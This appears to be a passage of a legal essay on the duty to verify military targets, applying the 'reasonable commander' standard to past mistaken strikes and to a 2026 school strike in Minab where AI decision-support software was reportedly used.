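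The force would also have to test the second program. In Litvak's *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one automated reviewer caught about 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, while two others caught at most 2.3%. Those two were designed for machine-learning papers but caught fewer than 3% of the errors planted in those too. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so even the best system might have raised too many to be useful in a busy headquarters.

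The seven errors that every system in Litvak's study missed were all omissions he had made by deleting information from a paper. Target files can also omit information. If nobody has recorded that a former barracks is now a clinic, neither a second program nor a reviewer will discover it by rereading the file. Someone has to look at new imagery, a public map or another source outside the system.

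## Judging a past decision, with four earlier incidents

When a judge reviews a strike that killed civilians by mistake, the judge knows that the target was wrong, but the officer who approved it did not. A judge who forgets this will condemn nearly every mistake. But if the judge considers only what the officer actually knew, an officer who never opened the file has a complete defence. The "reasonable commander" test, which the judges used in Karadžić's appeal, is meant to avoid both results.

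### The reasonable commander

The test goes back to a 1948 trial at Nuremberg, usually called the *Hostage* case. Lothar Rendulic commanded a German army retreating from Finland into northern Norway in late 1944. His troops burned homes across two counties and forced the inhabitants to leave. He argued that this was necessary to slow a Soviet advance, which never came. The American judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and acquitted him on this charge, holding that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal.

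Lawyers call this principle the Rendulic Rule. Nobuo Hayashi explains in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) that a mistake must now be objectively reasonable as well as honest. An attacker who errs because he did not check whether the available information was accurate has acted unreasonably.

Rendulic might have failed this test. Historians whose work Hayashi summarises found that he thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. The plan to devastate all of it came from Josef Terboven, who ran occupied Norway for Hitler and had political reasons for emptying the north before the Allies arrived. The prosecutors did not press Rendulic on his motives, and the judges accepted his account of the military danger without questioning it. The rule is still in use despite the weak case behind it, but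 the trial shows that a court can easily accept a reason that a commander gives only afterwards.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) made the test more exact in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected if they made reasonable use of the available information. The *Strugar* judges took a similar approach to verification when they rejected the unsupported claim about enemy forces in Dubrovnik.

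"Reasonable use" matters for anyone reviewing AI recommendations. If the phone repairman's trade is in his file, that information is available to the reviewer, even if the screen shows only a score. If nobody had recorded his trade and no feasible check would have revealed it, the reviewer may have acted reasonably in approving him.

A commander also cannot use a lack of information as an excuse if they never tried to collect it. The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, which reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". The report left commanders and aircrew some discretion over which resources to use, but it also required an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. A court can therefore ask why a headquarters did not know something.

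### State responsibility, crime and discipline

A mistaken strike can lead to three kinds of proceedings, each requiring proof of something different. The ICTY committee recorded consequences of all three kinds from the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999.

| Type of responsibility | Who answers | What someone must prove | What happened after the embassy bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
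| State responsibility | The state | The state broke a rule, for example by omitting a feasible precaution | The United States agreed to pay China $28 million, and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead |
| Criminal liability | An individual | The person acted with intention or recklessness, and not just negligently | The committee advised against an investigation |
| Internal discipline | An employee or member of the forces | The person fell short of the organisation's own standards | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers |

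The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission gave one of the few international rulings on a state's failure to take precautions. In 2004, it held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions when two Eritrean aircraft, whose intended target was the airport in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, dropped cluster bombs near a school. The commission did not find that the pilots meant to hit the school, and the same evidence might not have convicted anyone of a crime.

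An inquiry that clears an officer therefore does not prove that the state complied with Article 57. Nor does a payment prove a breach, because governments often pay without admitting liability. The U.S. State Department's *State Legal Adviser on PRC Embassy Bombing Compensation* records that the embassy payment was negotiated over five rounds of talks, and that China agreed in return to pay for damage that demonstrators had done to American diplomatic buildings.

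None of the four incidents below involved modern AI. The USS Vincennes and the Patriot missile batteries used automated systems, while in Belgrade and Kabul people identified the target themselves. In each case, people had to decide whether to trust someone else's identification of a building, a car or a dot on a radar screen.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies, about 300 metres away.

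The staff had weeks to locate the target correctly. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, gave the Chinese government the official American explanation. CIA officers began considering the agency as a target in March. They had its street address but needed coordinates, and in mid-April an officer worked them out from building numbers on parallel streets. The method works only if the streets share the same numbering, and these did not, so it gave the embassy's location.

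Later reviewers examined the target's military value, the best way to attack it and the risk to its neighbours, but none questioned its location. Their databases still had the embassy at its old address across the city. The no-strike list repeated this error because its compilers had not built it independently. At the American military's European headquarters, staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in the database, a check that could reveal a typing error but not a wrong building.

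The embassy's correct address was in the phone book and on the official list of diplomats. American officials had visited the building, and some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted them about the target.

One CIA officer did doubt the target. Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, told Congress that this officer heard about the target by chance and remembered that the targeted agency's headquarters was a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May, three days before the attack, and that evening found information supporting his suspicion. He then left for a training course without passing it on. When he called again on 7 May, the bomber was already on its way, and the people he spoke to thought he meant that the building was a different but still lawful target.

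Tenet, then director of the CIA, told his staff that they would not hide behind "stretched resources or time pressures". The ICTY committee, whose conclusion concerned only criminal liability, blamed neither the aircrew, who had received the wrong target, nor senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency.

Staff could have found the mistake by asking whether the building really was the agency's headquarters, even though, as Pickering stressed, nobody was looking for the embassy. Someone who knew Belgrade could probably have answered within a day, and the headquarters was not about to move. The check was feasible on every reading discussed earlier, even the permissive American one of 2015, because it would not have endangered the mission or any troops.

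The committee also reasoned that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. This is fair when judging a whole campaign, but it does little to defend the people who approved this target. Tenet said the CIA had never before proposed and assembled a target package entirely on its own, and Pickering said nobody had used the location method for any other target. NATO's good record with its usual methods was therefore no evidence that this one worked. Similarly, if a headquarters replaces its analysts with new software, the analysts' record is no evidence of the software's accuracy.

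### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and its route to Dubai took it towards the ship.

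The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructed the engagement almost second by second. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the actual decision.

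The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the aircraft, which was climbing along a civilian air route and sending a civilian identification code. But early in the flight an operator had picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still set to listen to the area around the airfield. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14. Shortly before Rogers fired, a sailor reported that it was descending, and the officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on as fact. Crist wrote that a quick look at this officer's console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

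The sailor's report is still hard to explain. Medical experts told the inquiry that people under stress may reject data that do not fit what they expect. In his history *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's historical command, points to a mix-up of track numbers. The computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to an American jet that was descending to its carrier. When Rogers asked about the old number, he received correct information about the jet, not the airliner. Both explanations may be right. The mix-up would explain where the false report came from, and the crew's expectations would explain why nobody compared it with the screen.

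The commander of USS Sides, another ship nearby, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily without a fighter's radar emissions, and correctly judged it to be an airliner. Cox writes that the commander did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave its crew a better view.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found no culpable conduct on board, but the Pentagon faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Central Command had issued one administrative censure, but the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn in a memorandum that opens the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

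The feasibility test gives different results for different people. Rogers had a gun battle to direct and an aircraft approaching at five or six miles a minute. He had already let it come closer than the 20 miles at which he had permission to fire. Judged on those minutes alone, he could reasonably rely on an experienced adviser. The adviser had time for the check that mattered, because reading an altitude takes a second or two.

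Crowe rightly objected that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle, but he also recommended that officers confirm important reports, such as one of descending altitude, when the captain is about to fire. He doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, whereas Crist thought the false report "may have been pivotal". Their disagreement matters for deciding what caused the deaths, but not for deciding whether the adviser should have looked, because he could not know beforehand whether looking would make a difference.

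The Navy had months to take other precautions. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so the captain depended on others to report it. The crew sent repeated warnings on two distress frequencies, but the airliner's pilots may not have been monitoring the relevant one, according to UPI's (1988) report on an inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO also found that the ship could not hear the pilots talk to air traffic controllers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*. It was probably feasible to put a suitable radio on a warship that would operate under a busy air route.

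No court ruled on this. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice and set out its claim in *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990). The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid the victims' families without admitting liability.

### The Patriot shoot-downs, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed its two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

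Article 57 protects civilians, so a force does not breach it by killing allied aircrew by mistake. The incidents are still useful because the weapon crews had to decide whether to act on a machine's label.

A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. The jet did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board found that they had followed the rules for self-defence. It also thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

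The crew could not have known that. If the label had been right, waiting might have killed them, so it would be harsh to call waiting a feasible precaution. Better precautions were possible before the alarm. The board found that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad and did not reflect the weapons Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the friendly aircraft around them.

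In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software. It counted about 41,000 allied flights during the campaign and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 allied flights for each engagement, even a very low rate of false alarms could produce more false targets than real ones, just as the classifier in the invented city flagged more civilians than fighters. Commanders knew before the war that they would have many of their own aircraft in the air, so planning for false alarms was feasible, even though the crew had only a minute once one occurred.

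The commanders are harder to excuse for the second shoot-down, because by then everyone knew that a Patriot could mistake a friendly jet for a missile. The errors were not identical, since the system reportedly mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The ten days between the shoot-downs may have been too short to correct software or retrain crews, but they were long enough to require a second confirmation before firing at anything that was not clearly about to hit someone.

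### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The Americans had intelligence that another attack was coming and that the attackers would use a white Corolla.

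The strike team followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They saw him stop at a building they associated with Islamic State and load containers they took for explosives. The building was his employer's office, and the containers probably held water. White Corollas were among the most common cars in Kabul, so the description fitted many innocent drivers.

Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and presented his conclusions in November 2021. He called it an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. The drone's video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the missile launch, though Said considered this easy to miss in real time. The defense secretary later accepted his commanders'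 advice not to punish anyone.

Some checks were impossible. American troops could no longer send someone into the city to look at the car, and if they had let a real bomber reach the airport, many people might have died. But eight hours was long enough for someone outside the team to argue against the identification. That person could have asked what else the containers might hold, who used the building and how many white Corollas the drones had seen that day. Said himself recommended such a "red team" for future strikes.

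Adding a precaution after an accident does not prove that it was unreasonable to lack it before, because people learn from accidents. But armed forces had used red teams for many years, so using one here would not have required a new idea. Under Wolf's test, it was probably a feasible precaution that the team omitted. Said found that the mistake was honest, but an honest mistake can still result from too little checking.

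### Telling urgency from a missed check

Given these incidents, it seems useful to compare the time each check would have taken with the time available for it. The figures in the last column are estimates.

| Incident | Time available | What someone could have done | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | About three weeks after staff chose the location | Ask a person who knew the city, or look in the phone book | Minutes to a day |
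| Vincennes | Less than five minutes for the captain | Read the altitude on the console | Seconds |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About one minute | Narrow the classification criteria and complete the communications link | Days or weeks, before the battery went into action |
| Kabul | About eight hours | Have an outsider challenge the identification | Perhaps an hour |

Whether a check was feasible depends on more than the time available. The crew of the Vincennes had far less time than the team in Kabul, but the short deadline does not excuse their omission of a check that would have taken almost no time. In Kabul, American soldiers could not have inspected Ahmadi's car no matter how many hours they had.

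A judge also has to ask what would have happened if the attackers had waited. In Belgrade, nothing would have happened, because the headquarters would still have been there the following week. The Patriot crew believed they would be dead within a minute. In Kabul, the danger was much greater when the car was on the road to the airport than when it was parked in a courtyard under a drone's camera.

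Urgency is a weaker excuse when the attacker contributed to it, as when a headquarters overloads its reviewers. Cox writes that the Vincennes had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after one of them fired near its helicopter. Rogers did have only four minutes, but a judge who considers only what happened after the radar contact leaves out the decision to pursue the gunboats.

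The cases also show why neither the machine nor the human should be trusted by default. The Vincennes crew misreported correct data from the ship's system, while the Patriot crew accepted a false label from theirs. A review process has to be able to catch both kinds of error.

### Records a later judge would need

Memories of such events are unreliable. On the Vincennes, three others on watch supported the sailor who reported that the aircraft was descending, but the tapes show that it climbed the whole time. Without the tapes, an inquiry would probably have believed all four.

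Even those tapes were incomplete. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, investigators could determine which buttons many junior operators had pressed and what data was on their screens, but not what the people who made the decision (the captain, his air-warfare adviser and the officer directing the ship's tactics) had done at their own consoles.

For an AI recommendation, a judge would need at least the following:

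| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| The screen as the reviewer saw it, with the score, threshold and software version | Whether a sign of error was visible |
| Which underlying files the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer looked |
| A short reason for the approval and for any check left out | Whether a later explanation matches the original one |
| Any doubts that staff raised, and who received them | Whether a warning got lost |
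| Known error rates, and who set the threshold, staffing and daily volume | Whether planners had made proper review impossible |

A record of reasons would have made it much harder for Rendulic to present a political order as his own military judgment. In Belgrade, the target file did not record how the officer had found the location. Tenet concluded that these files should include the evidence for the location and how confident staff are in it. If the file had included the note "estimated from the numbering of nearby streets", a reviewer would have had an obvious reason to check.

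Software can save most of this automatically, but someone has to write the reasons. In the invented targeting cell, spending 30 seconds on the reasons for each of 100 nominations would take 50 minutes a day, or 2% of the reviewers' time. At 1,000 nominations a day, it would take more than a fifth of their time. A busy cell could write reasons only for the targets it approves, and require more detail for homes and for cases where someone has skipped a normal check.

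Records can also be produced without a real review. A reviewer may paste the same sentence into every file, and a log that shows a document open for five minutes does not prove that anyone read it. A judge should therefore compare the reasons across many files. If a reviewer gave identical reasons for 200 different people, that is evidence that the reviewer did not consider each case.

### Whether secrecy leaves attackers to judge themselves

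The attacker usually holds the records of what information was available at the time and can classify them. Critics object that a test based on that information is worthless if only the attacker can find out what it was.

The incidents give this objection considerable support. After the airliner was destroyed, Crowe told the public that it had been diving and had left its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported the inquiry's finding that it was climbing inside the corridor. The Pentagon also withheld the fact that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. The military first defended the Kabul strike, then admitted its mistake 19 days later, after journalists had shown who Ahmadi was.

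The ICTY committee had the same problem. It relied mostly on public documents and tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest. When the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents, NATO answered only in general terms. The committee did not speak to anyone who had directed or carried out the bombing. Its advice not to investigate is therefore weak evidence that NATO took all feasible precautions.

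Even an accurate inquiry may convince nobody if the attacker conducts it. China's foreign minister told Pickering that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. The United States had given a detailed account and admitted embarrassing failures, but China could not check that account.

Secrecy does not have to prevent every outside review. In the embassy case, staff of the House intelligence committee examined the original targeting documents, and the committee interviewed the CIA officer who had raised doubts and the officers he had telephoned. These reviewers belonged to a separate branch of the same government. After the loss of the Tornado, the British board investigated the conduct of an ally's battery. At Iran's request, ICAO took up the destruction of Flight 655 within two weeks, although Iran then rejected its conclusions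 as well.

Governments can also publish more than they often say they can. In 1988 the Pentagon released a minute-by-minute account of how the crew of one of its most advanced warships had used their consoles, after removing names and some technical details. So a military today can probably disclose how long a reviewer spent on an AI recommendation and which checks the reviewer skipped, without revealing its informants or the details of its software.

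If a state fails to produce its review logs, a court could draw conclusions from that failure. The reasoning would be similar to that in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state may rely more freely on inferences when its opponent has exclusive control over the place where the evidence lies. This helps only if a court has jurisdiction over the state, which is rare. It also does little in a criminal trial, where missing records usually help the accused.

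## The 2026 Minab school strike judged by the standard

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Unlike the forces in the four earlier incidents, the Americans were using modern AI to help find targets. People still dispute whether the AI contributed to this mistake, partly because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

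### The school, the base and the dead

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that another wall separated a clinic from the base between 2022 and 2023. One expert he interviewed thought American planners might not have updated their list of targets.

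Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Later satellite images showed signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The school was therefore one of several buildings hit in an attack on what planners took to be a single military site.

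The highest death tolls come from Iran. In March, Iranian officials said 168 children had died, according to Reuters (2026). CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, but Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites them for a total of 168 people. The difference may come partly from confusion over whether the 168 included adults. Iranian officials have also given a figure above 175.

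Several other counts are lower. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, counted at least 156 dead according to Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), and 157 according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), in an assessment updated in October, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

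### What investigators have found about the mistake

Within two weeks, a preliminary American inquiry had concluded that US forces hit the school, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). According to New York Times reporting summarised by Natali Gbele in Völkerrechtsblog, Central Command took the coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) entry that labelled the school as a military objective. When a DIA entry is old, officers are supposed to consult data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides satellite imagery, before a strike. They apparently did not check this data well enough to notice that the entry was out of date.

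The government has said much less in public. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in May that the strike "correlated" with an American attack on the IRGC base. President Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

In July, CNN's sources described a more serious failure. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises CNN's report that senior commanders had ignored warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date. Officials said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", and that doing so led directly to the strike on the school.

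### What is known about the role of AI

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. The newspaper said that Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, worked with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. According to Gbele, the internal report denied that the technology had caused the misidentification and described a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime".

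In September, Bloomberg published a more critical account, citing Pentagon officials familiar with the internal investigation. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site Focus, summarises it. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Nobody corrected the database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven, which combines more than 150 sources, to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike.

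EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school's site as a target. That could mean the software passed on the DIA's label, ranked an existing entry highly, or examined images of the building and classified it as military. The software would have misidentified the school on its own only in the last case. In the other two, it would have repeated an old human mistake, perhaps making it look more credible.

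The early finding of human error and Bloomberg's account could therefore both be right. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible, but the person may have examined only the recommendation and not the building.

The evidence on the main points varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a school, separate from the base | Satellite images and archived web pages | Published, and outsiders can check it |
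| An American missile hit it | Leaked preliminary findings, Cooper's statement and the UN mission's report | The government has not directly accepted blame, and Trump has expressed doubt |
| The targeting database was out of date | Anonymous officials speaking to several news organisations | Leaked, but the accounts agree |
| Commanders ignored warnings | Anonymous officials speaking to CNN | Leaked |
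| Maven recommended the site, and staff relied on it too much | Officials speaking to Bloomberg | Leaked, and Palantir rejects blame |
| The attack was a war crime | The UN mission's report | Published, but the US government rejects it and lawyers disagree about its reasoning |

### Which checks were feasible

The attackers could have checked the building before the strike, because the school was not a fleeting target and they chose when the war would begin. American intelligence had listed the site as an IRGC facility for many years. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted hundreds of other strikes across Iran on the morning of the strike, but this pace does not explain why nobody had corrected the listing in the preceding weeks or years.

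Newer imagery was available without sending a drone over Minab. According to Kalinin, satellite images had shown walls and separate entrances for almost ten years. A wall that cuts a building off from a base, together with a separate entrance, is a good reason to find out who uses the building. A wall alone does not prove that a building has become a school, since bases have internal walls too.

An open-source search could then have answered that question, since the school had a website and had been visible online for years. Gbele cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who argues that journalists identified the building as civilian using only open sources, so military staff probably could have done the same.

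Before the strike, the images gave an analyst a reason to look further, and the analyst could have searched a map for the coordinates without knowing what was there. The journalists did have an advantage, since they knew that a school had been hit and could search for its name, whereas the analyst had only the coordinates and a military label. That difference would be a reasonable excuse if nothing had pointed to a change of use.

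The 2019 note is harder to judge. If the planners did not know about the separate system, they could hardly be expected to search it. The people who ran the two systems could have connected them, or at least had someone copy corrections from one to the other. As with the embassy in Belgrade, somebody in the government had useful information that did not reach the planners.

The number of targets does not make these checks infeasible either. Suppose looking at a recent image and searching a public map takes 15 minutes per target. Checking the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day would then take 250 hours, or a day and a quarter for twenty people working ten hours a day. The same staff would need about 17 days to check the more than 13,660 targets of the whole campaign. Some sites would take much longer, but staff could have started with old entries and with buildings near the edge of a base.

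All three approaches to feasibility discussed earlier would probably require the check. It was practically possible, and fifteen minutes of preparation would not have endangered the mission or any troops. Under Wolf's test, the possible benefit was the lives of everyone in the school.

The rules on doubt are less useful here, because the planners seem to have had none. Kalinin quotes a Pentagon official who said staff had been confident in their intelligence. Their confidence came from an entry that no one had properly checked, so it could not replace verification.

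### Who should have made the check

Like the pilot in Ekelhof's example, the crew that launched the missile probably had little discretion and no independent view of the building. The officers who prepared and approved the target list were much better placed to take precautions, because they could ask for recent images, question the age of an entry or leave a building off the list until someone had checked it.

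DIA analysts were responsible for information that others would use in attacks. An analyst who filed the entry when the building still belonged to the base made no mistake. The failure was not updating it later. It is debatable whether someone who maintained the database years before the war helped to "plan" this attack, but the commanders who relied on the database in 2026 clearly did.

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who received the warnings have the weakest excuse. Knowing that the database contained old entries would have been enough reason to order a check of those entries before attacking, even if the commanders did not suspect this particular school.

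The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm. According to Kalinin's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, such teams shrank by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team checked the Minab site before the strike. Lawfare argued that the investigation into the strike should consider whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's dismantling of these structures helped make it possible.

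The cuts could have had a large effect. At 15 minutes per target, ten people working ten hours a day could have checked 1,000 targets in two and a half days, while one person would have needed 25 days. But the team may never have been responsible for reviewing every target, and other staff could have done the same check. The strike might therefore have happened even without the cuts.

Cutting staff raises the same legal problem as buying software in peacetime, because it may happen before anyone is planning an attack. But if the planners of this attack knew that only one person was left to check for risks to civilians, they should have assigned that task to someone else.

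### Whether AI changed what the planners owed

Gbele argues that a force using AI decision-support systems must take precautions to ensure that those systems are accurate and reliable, in addition to verifying the target. She would base this requirement on either the duty to verify or the duty concerning means and methods, although lawyers still debate whether such software counts as a means or method.

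A critic could reply that the Minab strike can be judged without a theory about AI. An outdated entry could have led to the same strike if analysts had used paper maps, and they would have had the same duty to check its age. The Belgrade bombing involved this sort of mistake without any AI. On the evidence so far, the failure to look at recent images is enough to suggest a breach, regardless of Maven's role.

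Gbele's argument adds more if staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence. They may then have skipped a check because they thought the software had already done it, while Palantir considered that check somebody else's responsibility. A commander who relied on Maven to find outdated intelligence should have established whether it could.

Central Command could fairly easily have tested whether Maven flagged outdated entries. It could have taken 20 sites whose use had changed, given Maven the old entries and recorded how many produced a warning. If Maven had flagged only two, staff would have known that the absence of a warning meant very little. Such a test falls under the duty to verify for the same reason that tests of human reviewers do.

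AI may also have made additional checks feasible. A program that combines many sources could compare the date of a database entry with the dates of later images and flag any visible changes. It could not have used the 2019 note without access to the system that contained it. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new tools may not have been ready in February, but a program can compare dates without advanced AI.

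Gbele writes that using AI "expands the scope" of the duty to verify but leaves the legal threshold the same. Because the planners still had to do everything feasible, relying on software gave them one more thing to check.

### The best defence of the planners

Cooper told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a post on a Duke University blog, agrees that it is complex and points out that the school was one site in a campaign of more than 13,660 targets. This and the other facts that have come out can support a reasonable defence.

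The planners were attacking a real military base and relied on intelligence from the agency responsible for it. According to The New York Times, the DIA had traditionally paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, so an old entry for a naval site was an institutional failure rather than one officer's carelessness. The planners also had good reason to strike many sites at once, before Iran could move its equipment. One mistake among 13,660 targets would be an error rate of less than 0.01%, so the planners could cite the ICTY committee's reasoning about precautions that rarely fail.

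Reliance on the DIA is the strongest part of this defence, since no commander can personally investigate thousands of buildings. But the planners had a procedure for dealing with old entries, and they had reason to expect problems in this part of the database. Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority of the war, which turned sites that had received little attention into urgent targets, and the entries for those sites were the ones that most needed to be checked again.

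The low error rate is less persuasive. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many other targets were wrong, and CNN reported broader gaps in the targeting database. Even if Minab was the only mistake, that would not justify skipping a quick check that the force's own procedure called for. The ICTY committee's reasoning is more convincing when staff have followed a sound procedure and still missed something.

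The school stood beside a military base, which explains how the mistake began but does not make the strike lawful. Boothby (2026) concludes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the school was a civilian object unless someone was using it for military purposes or it had become a military objective for another reason. The UN mission found that the building was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a missile that missed the base. Iran can be criticised for leaving the school there, but under Article 51 of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions.

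On the available evidence, the United States probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon's files could change that conclusion if they show, for example, that an officer examined recent images and had good reason to believe the IRGC was still using the building. If the files confirm that commanders ignored warnings, the case against them becomes much stronger.

### Whether the strike was also a war crime

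Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) explains that war crimes are only a subset of violations of the laws of war. Boothby thinks the attack appears to have breached the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects, but likewise treats criminal liability as a narrower matter.

The UN mission went further, finding in September 2026 "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target, according to Rona (2026) in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. It also found that a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd the same day was a war crime. Central Command denies responsibility for that attack.

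Lawyers who accept that the strike was unlawful have still criticised the mission's reasoning. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The Opinio Juris commentary on the mission's report rejects the war-crimes analysis as unconvincing, though the commentator has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

An attack is normally indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one. At Minab, the planners apparently chose a specific building and believed it was military. Calling the strike indiscriminate therefore requires arguing that they checked so little that they could not credibly claim to be aiming at a military objective.

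What the commanders knew also matters. If they were warned that the database was unreliable and went ahead to save time, that would support a finding of recklessness. If nobody noticed the age of the entry, the mistake looks more like negligence. CNN's report about the warnings is therefore more important for criminal liability than Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site.

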